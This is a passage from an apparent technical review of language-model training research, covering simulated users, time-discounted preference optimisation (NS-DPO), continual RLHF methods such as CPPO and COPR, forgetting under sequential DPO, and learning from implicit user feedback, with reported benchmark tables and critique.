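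The 9B version matched real users on 94% of the behavioral features in one benchmark, compared with 81% for the best competitor, Claude Opus 5. It also came closest to reproducing agents' success rates with real users on τ-bench, with an average error of 0.07 across levels of task difficulty, while GPT-5.5 had an error of 0.19. However, Osim-8B, an earlier simulator, did slightly better on an index combining behavior and success rates, and a judge could still easily tell MIMESIS's conversations from human ones. In the desk lamp task, the 9B version refused to identify itself at all and asked for a transfer, so training on difficult behavior can make a simulator too difficult.

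### Training agents with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues then used MIMESIS to train a Qwen3-8B agent. The training procedure and the eight environments came from UserRL, a 2025 framework for reinforcement learning with simulated users. They trained the agent in five of the environments and tested it in all eight. Nine other language models played the user in the tests.

A second version of the agent also learned from coaching notes. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the agent's reply together with the simulator's private thought and next message, and writes a short note on how to improve the reply. A copy of the agent then reads the note and recalculates the probability of every token in the original reply. Each token gets a weight:

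weight = σ(5 · log[probability with the note / probability without it])

A token gets a weight of 0.5 if the note doesn't change its probability, 0.97 if the note doubles it, and 0.03 if the note halves it. Training raises the probability of each token in proportion to its weight, alongside the usual GRPO update. This is another form of turn-level credit, and the finished agent doesn't receive notes. Phan and colleagues prove that such weights improve the policy if they tend to be larger for tokens with higher Q-values, which depends on the quality of the notes.

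The table shows scores averaged over the nine test simulators. The persuasion column leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user in that environment, so every agent scored zero with it.

| Training | Overall | Customer service | Persuasion | TravelGym | FunctionGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 2.4 | 44.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.1 | 14.1 | 34.6 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
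| GRPO with MIMESIS | 29.5 | 15.6 | 43.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| GRPO with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.1 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

Under all nine simulators, the agent trained with MIMESIS had a higher overall score than the one trained with GPT-5.5, and coaching raised the score further. The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the published scores for the eight environments don't average to the overall score. The gains also varied by environment. In customer service, where Phan and colleagues had shown that GPT-5.5 was too easy a user, switching to MIMESIS added only 1.4 points. In persuasion, training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse, and training with MIMESIS only left its score where it had been before training. Coaching helped in TravelGym but slightly lowered the scores in customer service and FunctionGym.

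The training algorithm mattered about as much as the simulator. InfoPO, which assigns credit to turns differently, averaged only 26.6 overall with MIMESIS as the simulated user. Phan and colleagues didn't test any of these agents with people, and they warn that simulators from different developers may share the same biases.

### Testing the trained assistants with people

Suh and colleagues did test with people. They trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. All four simulated users were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three role-played a user: one plainly, one after a real user's first message, and one with a personality such as "impatient". The fourth was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Two LLM judges scored the training conversations.

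The first two results columns give those judges' scores, out of 100, with two test simulators. Suh and colleagues built the second simulator from later WildChat conversations, and no assistant had trained with it. The last two columns show how often the trained assistant beat the untrained one. The first of these covers WildBench, a test that uses real requests and three other LLM judges, and the second covers tests with people.

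| Assistant trained with | Score with plain role-play | Score with unseen simulator | WildBench wins (%) | Wins with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (untrained) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Plain role-play | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9 | not tested |
| Role-play with personalities | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3 | not tested |
| Simulator fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 58.1 |

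The 283 participants worked on blog posts, stories or personal statements. Training with plain role-play raised the assistant's score by 20 points with the simulator it was trained with, but participants chose its replies over the untrained assistant's 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with role-play 57.3% of the time. The two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 when tested with role-play, so that test would not have shown this difference.

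At each turn, participants saw a reply from each of two assistants, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. Both assistants shared a transcript, so the study compared their replies rather than the conversations each would have produced alone. WildBench also uses fixed transcripts. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant for each simulator, so the intervals don't cover differences between training runs. The result needs repeating, but it is the most direct evidence that a better simulator can produce an assistant people prefer.

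Plain role-play may still work in other settings. CollabLLM trained an assistant with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and participants in a separate study rated the trained assistant above the untrained version. The reward included a comparison with a reference document or answer, which may have made up for some of the simulator's faults.

### Transfer between simulators and the role of the judge

Researchers often test an assistant with simulators it did not train with. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared two agents whose simulated users in training were different-sized versions of the same model. After four passes through the training tasks, each did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. These were single training runs tested on 34 tasks, so the gaps may not be stable.

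Suh and colleagues suggest using such tests as a cheap substitute for trials with people. In their data, the unseen simulator ranked the two assistants in the same order as people did. But plain role-play appeared to improve the assistant by 12 points when tested with the simulator, while people saw no improvement. Tests with simulators could also overstate the gains of the agents trained with MIMESIS, even though those gains held up across nine simulators.

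The judges may explain part of this discrepancy. The two judges that scored the assistants with the unseen simulator had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant could have learned to write responses that they score highly, regardless of which simulator played the user. The WildBench judges were not used in training, and their scores showed a much smaller improvement. Bias in the judges can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant that people preferred was trained with the same two judges. Measuring how much simulators and judges share errors would require training runs that vary both.

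### Remedies and their limits

Using a larger model to play the user doesn't seem to solve the problem. Suh and colleagues found no clear gain from moving the role-playing simulator to a newer model with 32 billion parameters. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's WildBench win rate over the untrained one from 68% to 75%. A larger role-playing model may write more fluently without becoming more like a real user. *Not Every User Says It All* instead keeps one simulator and directly controls how much of the user's information reaches the agent.

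Real messages also have limits as training data. The users in Suh and colleagues' training set wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, so a simulator trained on their messages learns how people responded to those assistants. As training changes the new assistant, its replies may become unlike any in those conversations, and the simulator has to extrapolate how people would react. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a way to check for part of this problem by testing each simulator with an assistant that replies in five different styles. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, or simulating only a few turns at a time from points in real conversations. Both would need a continuing supply of recent conversations with real users.

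## Experiments on preference data that change over time

When a developer keeps collecting preference data, new judgements can contradict old ones. Training has to discount old comparisons to adapt to a new preference, but it has to keep enforcing them to preserve an old safeguard. Suppose raters in spring preferred long answers and a model that asks about other medicines before it suggests a dose. By autumn they prefer short answers, and in a few new comparisons the shorter reply skips the question about medicines. The developer wants to drop the preference for long answers and keep the preference for asking about medicines, but the dataset records both only as old comparisons.

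Researchers have mostly either discounted old data so that the model can change or constrained the model so that it doesn't lose what it learned earlier.

### Weighting comparisons by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, a revision of work from 2024, start by letting the hidden scores of the Bradley-Terry model depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

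The model will answer users at the present time, T, so training needs only the scores at T. An old comparison is evidence about those scores to the extent that preferences haven't moved since, so its weight shrinks with age:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(r(x, preferred, T) − r(x, rejected, T))

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, and the one before that γ². The rest of the derivation follows DPO and leaves a loss on the policy alone:

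loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(β log[π(preferred | x) / π₀(preferred | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)])

This method is called Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimisation (NS-DPO). It becomes ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1. It takes no more compute than DPO, but it requires a date for every comparison.

Take 100 comparisons between the same two styles, one per time step, with γ = 0.9. The 80 oldest votes favour A and the 20 most recent favour B. Ordinary DPO would learn that users prefer B 20% of the time. With discounting, the weights are:

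- recent votes for B: 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁹ = 8.78
- old votes for A: 0.9²⁰ + … + 0.9⁹⁹ = 1.22

B now has about 88% of the weight. If the change had come only five steps ago, B would have 41%. B needs seven votes to gain a majority.

Discounting also loses information. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each comparison, is a common measure of how much remains. Here it is about 19 out of 100. If users had preferred A 70% of the time throughout, an estimate from all 100 votes would typically be off by less than 5 percentage points, and the discounted estimate by more than 10.

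An alternative to discounting is a sliding window, which drops all data older than a cut-off. In this example, a window of 20 steps does slightly better than discounting, because it gives B all the weight and keeps 20 votes. But a window of 50 steps includes 30 old votes and gives B only 40% of the weight. A window therefore works best if you already know when the change happened.

Neither method's arithmetic depends on what the votes are about. It stays the same whether A is a long answer and B a short one, or A asks about other medicines and B doesn't.

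### What the regret bound assumes

Son and colleagues prove a limit on NS-DPO's regret, the gap in average present-day score between the trained policy and the best available one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is:

regret ≤ d · √B / n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d the number of adjustable parameters, and B the total distance that the best parameters move over the period. Because of the fourth root, halving the limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for preferences that never change.

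The proof covers log-linear policies, in which the features of each reply are fixed and training adjusts only how much each feature counts. It also assumes that every time step supplies a similar number of comparisons, that the reference policy produces a wide enough range of replies, and that the developer knows B. Preferences may jump or drift in any way as long as the total change stays within B. But if they keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to the data, and the limit rises as data accumulate.

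Knowing B matters because the theorem uses it to set the discount:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

The more preferences drift, the faster a developer should discount older data. In Son and colleagues' synthetic test, the parameters trace a curve of length π in eight dimensions over about 100 steps, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. A developer with real data can't measure such a curve. The HorizonBench researchers collected the closest figures from real people, but these cover everyday tastes over only two weeks.

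### Sudden and gradual drift

In the synthetic test, preferences stay fixed for the first third of the period, rotate gradually during the second, and stay fixed again in the last. Both NS-DPO and the sliding window predicted the final preferences much better than DPO. They were about equally accurate by the end, but NS-DPO took fewer training steps. NS-DPO also needed less tuning. Its accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, while the sliding window became less accurate when it was longer than the 33 time steps since preferences had settled. Son and colleagues compared the two methods only in this small test, so it's unclear whether discounting beats a window for language models.

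For the language model tests they trained Llama-2-7B on three datasets, each with invented dates from 1 to 100:

- In the first, a reward model called PairRM labels the early comparisons and another, ArmoRM, labels the later ones. The switch comes at step 51, 66 or 81.
- In the second, ArmoRM's helpfulness score supplies the early labels and its safety score the later ones, with either a sudden switch or a gradual blend. (The published formula for the blend runs backwards, presumably by mistake.)
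- In the third, survey answers from the United States gradually turn into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil.

The measure is the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks according to the latest preferences. NS-DPO's advantage over DPO was largest, up to 20 points, when the two sources of labels disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late. This is because NS-DPO gives newer pairs more weight. With a switch at step 81, only a fifth of the training data carry the new labels, but at γ = 0.95 they have 65% of the weight. IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, did poorly in the same conditions as DPO. On the gradual blend of helpfulness and safety, NS-DPO led DPO by more than 10 points. On the survey data, it scored above 60%, while the methods that ignore time scored about 55%. Adding the date to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO hardly helped.

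When preferences didn't change at all, NS-DPO did as well as DPO, even though discounting shrinks the effective sample. This dataset had about 100 comparisons per step, so at γ = 0.95 the effective sample was still nearly 3,900 out of 10,000. A developer who collects one comparison a week from each user would have a much smaller effective sample.

For the sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues set γ from the date of the switch, using the formula γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − date). This gives 0.91 for a switch at step 50 and 0.77 for a switch at step 80. Both values are low enough that comparisons from before the switch count for less than a hundredth as much as the newest ones. The results therefore show how well NS-DPO works for someone who knows when preferences changed. Son and colleagues used a fixed γ of 0.95 for the other two datasets, which is a fairer test.

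The tests also had no old preference worth keeping. In the switch from helpfulness to safety, the model is supposed to end up safer. If the order had been reversed, the same method would have unlearned the safety preference and scored well on the same measure for doing so. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important, an option they take from Carroll and colleagues' list. Under that choice, Alice's assistant would help her get fast food when she asked for it, even though she had earlier told it to refuse future requests for unhealthy food.

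### Protecting useful behaviour sample by sample

Continual learning methods address the opposite concern, catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sharp decline on earlier tasks. Developers usually guard against it by retraining on old and new data together, which is expensive, and sometimes impossible because the developer no longer has the old data or is not allowed to keep it.

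Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that early RLHF systems used, so that it can learn from a new dataset without the old one. For each reply y that the model generates, training maximises:

a · (PPO objective for y) − b · (log π(y | x) − log π_old(y | x))²

The first term raises or lowers the probability of the reply according to its reward. The second penalises any change from π_old, the policy at the end of the previous task. CPPO sets the weights a and b separately for each reply, depending on whether its probability and reward are unusually high or low within the batch.

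| Type of reply | Probability | Reward | Learning weight a | Retention weight b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | high | high | raised | raised |
| Overfitting | high | low | raised | lowered |
| High-variance | low | high | raised | lowered |
| Noisy | low | low | lowered | lowered |
| Normal | either is average | either is average | 1 | 1 |

The model thus keeps its behavior where it already does well, and can change where a likely response is bad or an unlikely one is good. One version of CPPO computes the weights from a fixed formula, and another learns them for each batch.

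Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO with the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policy and public attitudes changed from stage to stage, and say that an assistant should keep up. But CPPO's stated objective is to maximise the total reward over all the preferences learned so far, weighting early and recent ones equally. It also uses the newest reward model to choose which old behaviour to keep, assuming that old and new reward models give roughly the same scores on old prompts. In the pandemic example the scores would differ, since advice from March 2020 may be wrong two years later.

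The experiment avoids such reversals. It uses human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, first for posts about relationships and then for posts about 28 other topics, such as books, travel and cooking. The policy is a small GPT-2 model. A larger reward model, trained on all the preferences, scores the results.

| Method | Relationship posts, after first stage | Other posts, after second stage | All posts, at the end | Change on relationship posts in second stage |
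|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on each dataset in turn | 2.63 | 2.55 | 2.50 | −0.14 |
| PPO, retrained on both datasets | 2.63 | 2.73 | 2.67 | −0.06 |
| Best other continual method (HN-PPO) | 2.86 | 2.87 | 2.85 | −0.03 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.18 | 3.09 | 3.21 | +0.16 |
| Summaries written by people | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.90 | – |

CPPO beat even the model retrained on all the data, and its summaries of relationship posts improved while it trained on other topics. But it was already 0.55 points ahead of PPO after the first stage, before the data changed. Most of its final lead therefore comes from learning better in general. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that ordinary PPO was unstable with such small models.

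The reward model also scores CPPO's summaries above those written by people, but human raters disagreed. For summaries of 100 posts, they gave an average of 4.90 to the human-written ones, 4.73 to CPPO's and 4.37 to PPO's. CPPO therefore improves on PPO by this measure too, but the reward model overestimates how good its summaries are.

Forgetting affects the reward model as well as the policy. After training on the second dataset, the reward model's accuracy on relationship posts fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. With a penalty on changing the weights that had mattered most for the first dataset, it fell only to 72.0%. Without such protection, a policy could closely follow a reward model that has forgotten the old preferences.

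### Constraints from earlier policies

Continual Optimal Policy Regularization (COPR) does without reinforcement learning. It first appeared in *COPR* (2023), which gives the cost of full retraining whenever new feedback arrives as its motivation. The version described in *COPR* (2024) builds on the same formula for the best policy as DPO. To avoid computing the normalising constant Z, it considers only the replies that people ranked for a given prompt and asks how the best policy would divide its probability among them:

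target share of y = π_prev(y | x) · exp(r(y) / β) / (sum of the same product over all the ranked replies)

The rewards come directly from the ranking. With two replies, the preferred one gets ½ and the rejected one −½. If both were equally likely under the previous policy and β is 1, their target probabilities are 73% and 27%. Training moves the model towards these targets and no further, whereas DPO can keep widening the gap between the two replies as training continues.

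When the next dataset arrives, COPR keeps a small sample of the old comparisons, 5% in the main tests, together with their target shares. It then trains on the new data under a constraint for each earlier task i:

loss = (loss on new task + Σ λᵢ · (distanceᵢ − dᵢ)) / (1 + Σ λᵢ)

The distance measures how far the model is from the stored targets, and dᵢ is its value when the new task began. If the distance exceeds dᵢ, λᵢ grows and the constraint gains weight. Otherwise, λᵢ shrinks and the new task counts for more in training.

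The benchmark has three tasks in sequence: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Each task has its own automatic scorer, which gives ratings from 0 to 1. The table shows the revised results from *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led the work on CPPO. All the methods start from Llama-7B. The average for retraining is the plain mean of its three scores.

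| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | 0.031 |
| DPO, replaying 5% of old data | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| RLHF, retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

COPR comes close to full retraining, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the retraining scores vary by 0.04 to 0.07 between runs. Its advantage in retaining earlier tasks is less certain than its advantage in overall score. In the 2024 results, COPR lost 0.029 on earlier tasks, slightly more than DPO with replay. The constraints seem to matter, since removing them lowered the average score to 0.712 and raised the loss on earlier tasks to 0.056. Keeping 1% of the old data instead of 5% reduced the average score by only 0.01 in the 2024 tests.

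DPO with replay also produced repetitive text. In its output, 42% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 66% for COPR and 69% for text written by people. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DPO repeatedly widening the gap between the responses in the same replayed pairs. Human raters also favoured COPR, but they were revising GPT-4's ratings, so their judgments aren't independent of GPT-4's.

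None of these losses is catastrophic by Chen and colleagues' definition. Even fine-tuning on one task after another with no protection against forgetting lost only 0.043 on earlier tasks. The three tasks also don't conflict, because a model can summarise posts in one way and continue film reviews in another. COPR would have more difficulty if raters reversed their judgement about the same kind of prompt. The stored targets would then pull the model back towards the old answer, and λ would grow as the model moved away from it. The obsolete preference would keep constraining the model unless someone deleted it.

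### Eight training orders

A simpler practice is to run DPO on one dataset and then on the next, without replay or constraints. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, June 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B on four pairs of objectives, training on each pair in both orders. It trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights frozen.

Their accuracy measure is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the preferred reply more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change. The table's first two columns of figures track an objective when it came first, and the last column shows the same objective when it came second.

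| Dataset | Objective | Trained first | Trained first, after the other followed | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
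| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

Five of the eight training orders reduced accuracy on the earlier objective, by between 5.6 and 10.7 points. Both orders caused losses with HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements collected by Anthropic, and with HelpSteer2, which rates separate qualities of a reply. In PKU-SafeRLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness reduced accuracy on helpfulness, but the reverse order caused no loss. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the harmlessness signal, since many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe reply. In UltraFeedback, training on honesty slightly improved instruction following, and vice versa. These gains of about two points could be due to chance, given 700 test pairs, but the average margin between preferred and rejected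 replies also grew by well over half.

Comparing the last two columns suggests that the losses have less to do with memory than the word "forgetting" implies. Each objective's final score differed by at most four points between the two training orders. Helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 67.3% to 57.4% when harmlessness training followed it, but it reached only 58.7% when it was trained second. Training seems to produce a compromise between two objectives that the model can't fully satisfy together. In HH-RLHF, the conflict is visible from the start. Training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered accuracy on harmlessness to 41%. A model trained on both datasets at once would have shown how much of each loss was due to the order, but the study didn't include one.

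### Changes in individual pairs

A change in the average can hide opposite changes on many individual test pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in HH-RLHF, the model's margin in favour of the helpful reply shrank on most test pairs but grew on 39% of them. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the same order nearly doubled the average helpfulness margin but lowered accuracy by 10 points, so large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

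Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the pairs by how strongly the model favoured the better reply after the first stage. In that HH-RLHF run, the quarter of pairs with the largest margins lost the most, and the quarter with the smallest margins hardly changed. In UltraFeedback, the quarter with the largest margins gained the most. The largest margins would also move furthest if the second stage shrank or stretched every margin by the same proportion, so these results don't necessarily mean that training affected those pairs differently.

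### Do conflicting gradients explain the losses?

A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the weights. If the gradients of two objectives point in opposite directions, training on one works against the other. Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients during the second stage, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. The cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight orders. The overall change to the adapter was also at right angles to what the first stage had learned. They conclude there is little evidence of direct opposition, and suggest more indirect causes, such as drift in the model's internal representations or the lack of further training on the old objective.

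The measurement is weak evidence. The cosine was just as close to zero in UltraFeedback, where the objectives clearly help each other, since training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84%. If the cosine doesn't reveal strong cooperation, it may not reveal conflict either. The adapter has 84 million parameters, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Slight opposition can also add up over hundreds of steps. Bhandari and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because they used one reference batch and looked only at the adapter.

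### Deciding which old preferences still count

In all these experiments, the researchers made the change themselves, by switching reward models, countries, topics or datasets. Because they know what changed, they can test whether a method recovers from that kind of change, but the experiments don't show that people's preferences change in this way. Replacing American survey answers with Brazilian ones changes the population, and replacing PairRM with ArmoRM changes the scorer, but no individual in these datasets changes their mind. The datasets also don't change in response to the model, so they can't show how quickly a deployed assistant would reverse a preference it had learned from its users.

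Each method is also tested only on the part of the problem it was built for, so NS-DPO never has to preserve an old preference, and CPPO and COPR never have to abandon one. A better benchmark would reverse some preferences, such as those about length, keep others, such as asking about medicines, and measure both after training. Old safeguards would have to be rare in the recent data, as they often are in practice. At γ = 0.95, NS-DPO gives a comparison from the first of 100 steps 0.6% of the weight of a new one, even if the old comparison teaches a safeguard.

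People have to decide which comparisons belong in which group, because no discount factor or penalty can settle that. For matters of personal taste, the user should decide, and recency is a reasonable default until they say otherwise. Alice is an exception because she meant her earlier instruction to bind her later self, and only she can say whether she has withdrawn it. For rules that protect everyone, the developer has to decide and answer for the decision, relying on outside authorities where it lacks expertise, such as public health bodies for medical advice. The most recent raters have no special authority to repeal a safety rule, and may not know that their ratings could do so.

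Once someone has decided which preferences are standing rules and which can change, the methods are easy to adapt. NS-DPO could use a separate γ for each category and set it to 1 for standing rules. COPR could delete the stored examples of a rule that the developer has withdrawn. Sorting the comparisons would be harder, because a single vote can reflect both kinds of preference. When a rater prefers a short reply that skips the question about medicines to a long one that asks it, the vote may be about length, safety or both, and the dataset records only which reply won. Developers would need to ask raters for their reasons at the time of the vote, because adding a date later can't recover them.

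## Training on records of real conversations

Users often say what was wrong with an assistant's reply in their next message, whereas a rater's vote doesn't show why one reply won. They may ask for more detail, for example, or remind the assistant of a word limit. Such messages are implicit feedback, which is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that users give without being asked. There is a lot of it, but it is hard to interpret because users are writing to get something done, not to label replies.

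### What the records contain

Most of this work uses a public dataset that Zhao, Ren and colleagues describe in *WildChat* (2024). They gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously, and gathered about a million. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in the dataset's multi-turn conversations. About 27% were opening messages, 40% were new requests, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and just over 1% were praise. In the remaining 27%, users tried again with feedback, and such messages made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

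Feedback can be just a clarification, so it doesn't always mean that the reply was bad. Automatic labels also contain many errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. Only 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback. GPT-4o may do better, but the percentages above are probably rough.

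### Rewriting the failed reply

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). One version turns each message with feedback into a preference pair:

1. A language model reads the user's past conversations and summarises their preferences in a short persona.
2. The model rewrites the earlier reply in light of the feedback.
3. A reward model that reads the persona scores both replies, and the researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower. A further filter removes low-quality examples.
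4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite, with the persona added to the conversation so far.

The feedback itself doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to learn to give the improved reply before the user complains.

The pairs don't contain the answers that users criticised. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B write new replies to them. A user who asked for more detail was reacting to ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's may already have had enough detail.

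### Scoring replies with a user's persona

Many requests get no follow-up. For these, the other version of RLHI samples 64 replies and scores each one with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which is also given the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair. The reward model's weights are the same for everyone, so only the persona makes the reward specific to the user.

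Personas matter because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred expansive replies and 36% preferred concise ones, so a model that gave everyone expansive replies would annoy about a third of them. But WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their IP address, which several people may share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links conversations in a larger release of the dataset the same way, and treats its user-level results with caution for this reason.

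To test the models, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations from each of 100 users. Each model wrote a reply at every turn, and OpenAI's o3 compared it with ChatGPT's original. The rest of the transcript stayed fixed, so the test covers single replies in context. The table shows how often each model's reply won and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of single requests with no user history.

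| Training | Better fit to the user (%) | Better overall (%) | Better overall, persona in the prompt (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 38.2 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 52.5 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites made with the feedback | 54.6 | 52.0 | 54.9 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
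| Reward model with the persona | 61.0 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 77.9 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on information about the user. Rewriting raised the overall score by 19.5 points with the feedback and by 13.8 without it. Giving the reward model the persona added 3.4 points overall and 8.3 on fit to the user. Neither the feedback nor the persona made much difference on AlpacaEval, where there is no user to fit.

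The filters matter even more. Rewriting raised the overall score by about 23 points when Jin and colleagues included them, but by only 2.5 points without them. The method therefore relies heavily on a conventional reward model to select feedback. Filtering protects the model from harmful or careless feedback, but it may also discard reasonable requests from people with unusual tastes.

Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time. They judged on behalf of the original users, who never saw the new replies.

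### Self-distillation and the "YES or NO" example

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use neither rewrites nor a reward model. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows the model the user's next message, o, and measures how that changes the probability of each token in the reply that came before it:

advantage(i) = log[π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

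Here x is the conversation up to the reply y. For the probability in the numerator, the prompt also includes o, labeled as a future message from the user, with an instruction to use it as a guide. A token's advantage is positive if adding o makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Phan and colleagues' method of coaching notes, described earlier, uses the same ratio but needs a second model to write the notes.

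In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the assistant to answer YES or NO. The assistant replies, "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
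| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, because the reply should have ended after "YES". The word "water" receives little, because after "YES," the model would probably continue in a similar way with or without the complaint. Training then makes the model less likely to write a comma after "YES" and more likely to end the reply there. A single score for the whole reply would also have penalised the correct answer, "YES".

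Distillation usually trains one model to imitate another, but here the model learns to imitate how it would behave if it had already read the next message. The summed log-ratio, averaged over the model's own replies, equals −KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, o)), so raising this average brings the two distributions closer together.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward, apart from a normalising term. One assumption is that the model treats the next message as evidence about the reply that preceded it, following Bayes' rule:

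π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

This doesn't fit the example, because a complaint about extra words is most likely to follow a wordy reply. Bayes' rule would therefore make the wordy reply more probable, and training would reinforce it. SDPO does the opposite because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance for a new answer. The normalising term also varies with the reply, so maximising the log-ratio isn't the same as maximising the reward. The case for SDPO therefore depends on its experiments.

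### Results on benchmarks of single replies

The main experiment uses the dataset from *WildFeedback* (2024), which keeps about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. Of the dataset's roughly 20,000 conversations, 14,000 contain a follow-up message, and Kleine Buening and colleagues got about 50,000 examples from these. For comparison, they also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores.

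| Benchmark | What it tests | Untrained | Trained on WildFeedback | Trained on unfiltered WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Single replies to general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | Single replies to requests with checkable instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Single replies to maths and coding problems | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Single replies to writing requests | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
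| MMLU-Pro | Single answers to multiple-choice questions | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

All the training data came from conversations, but none of these benchmarks tests a model in conversation. The gains are small, and the scores were published without margins of error, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. With unfiltered data, the AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 for filtered data, and the score on hard prompts fell slightly.

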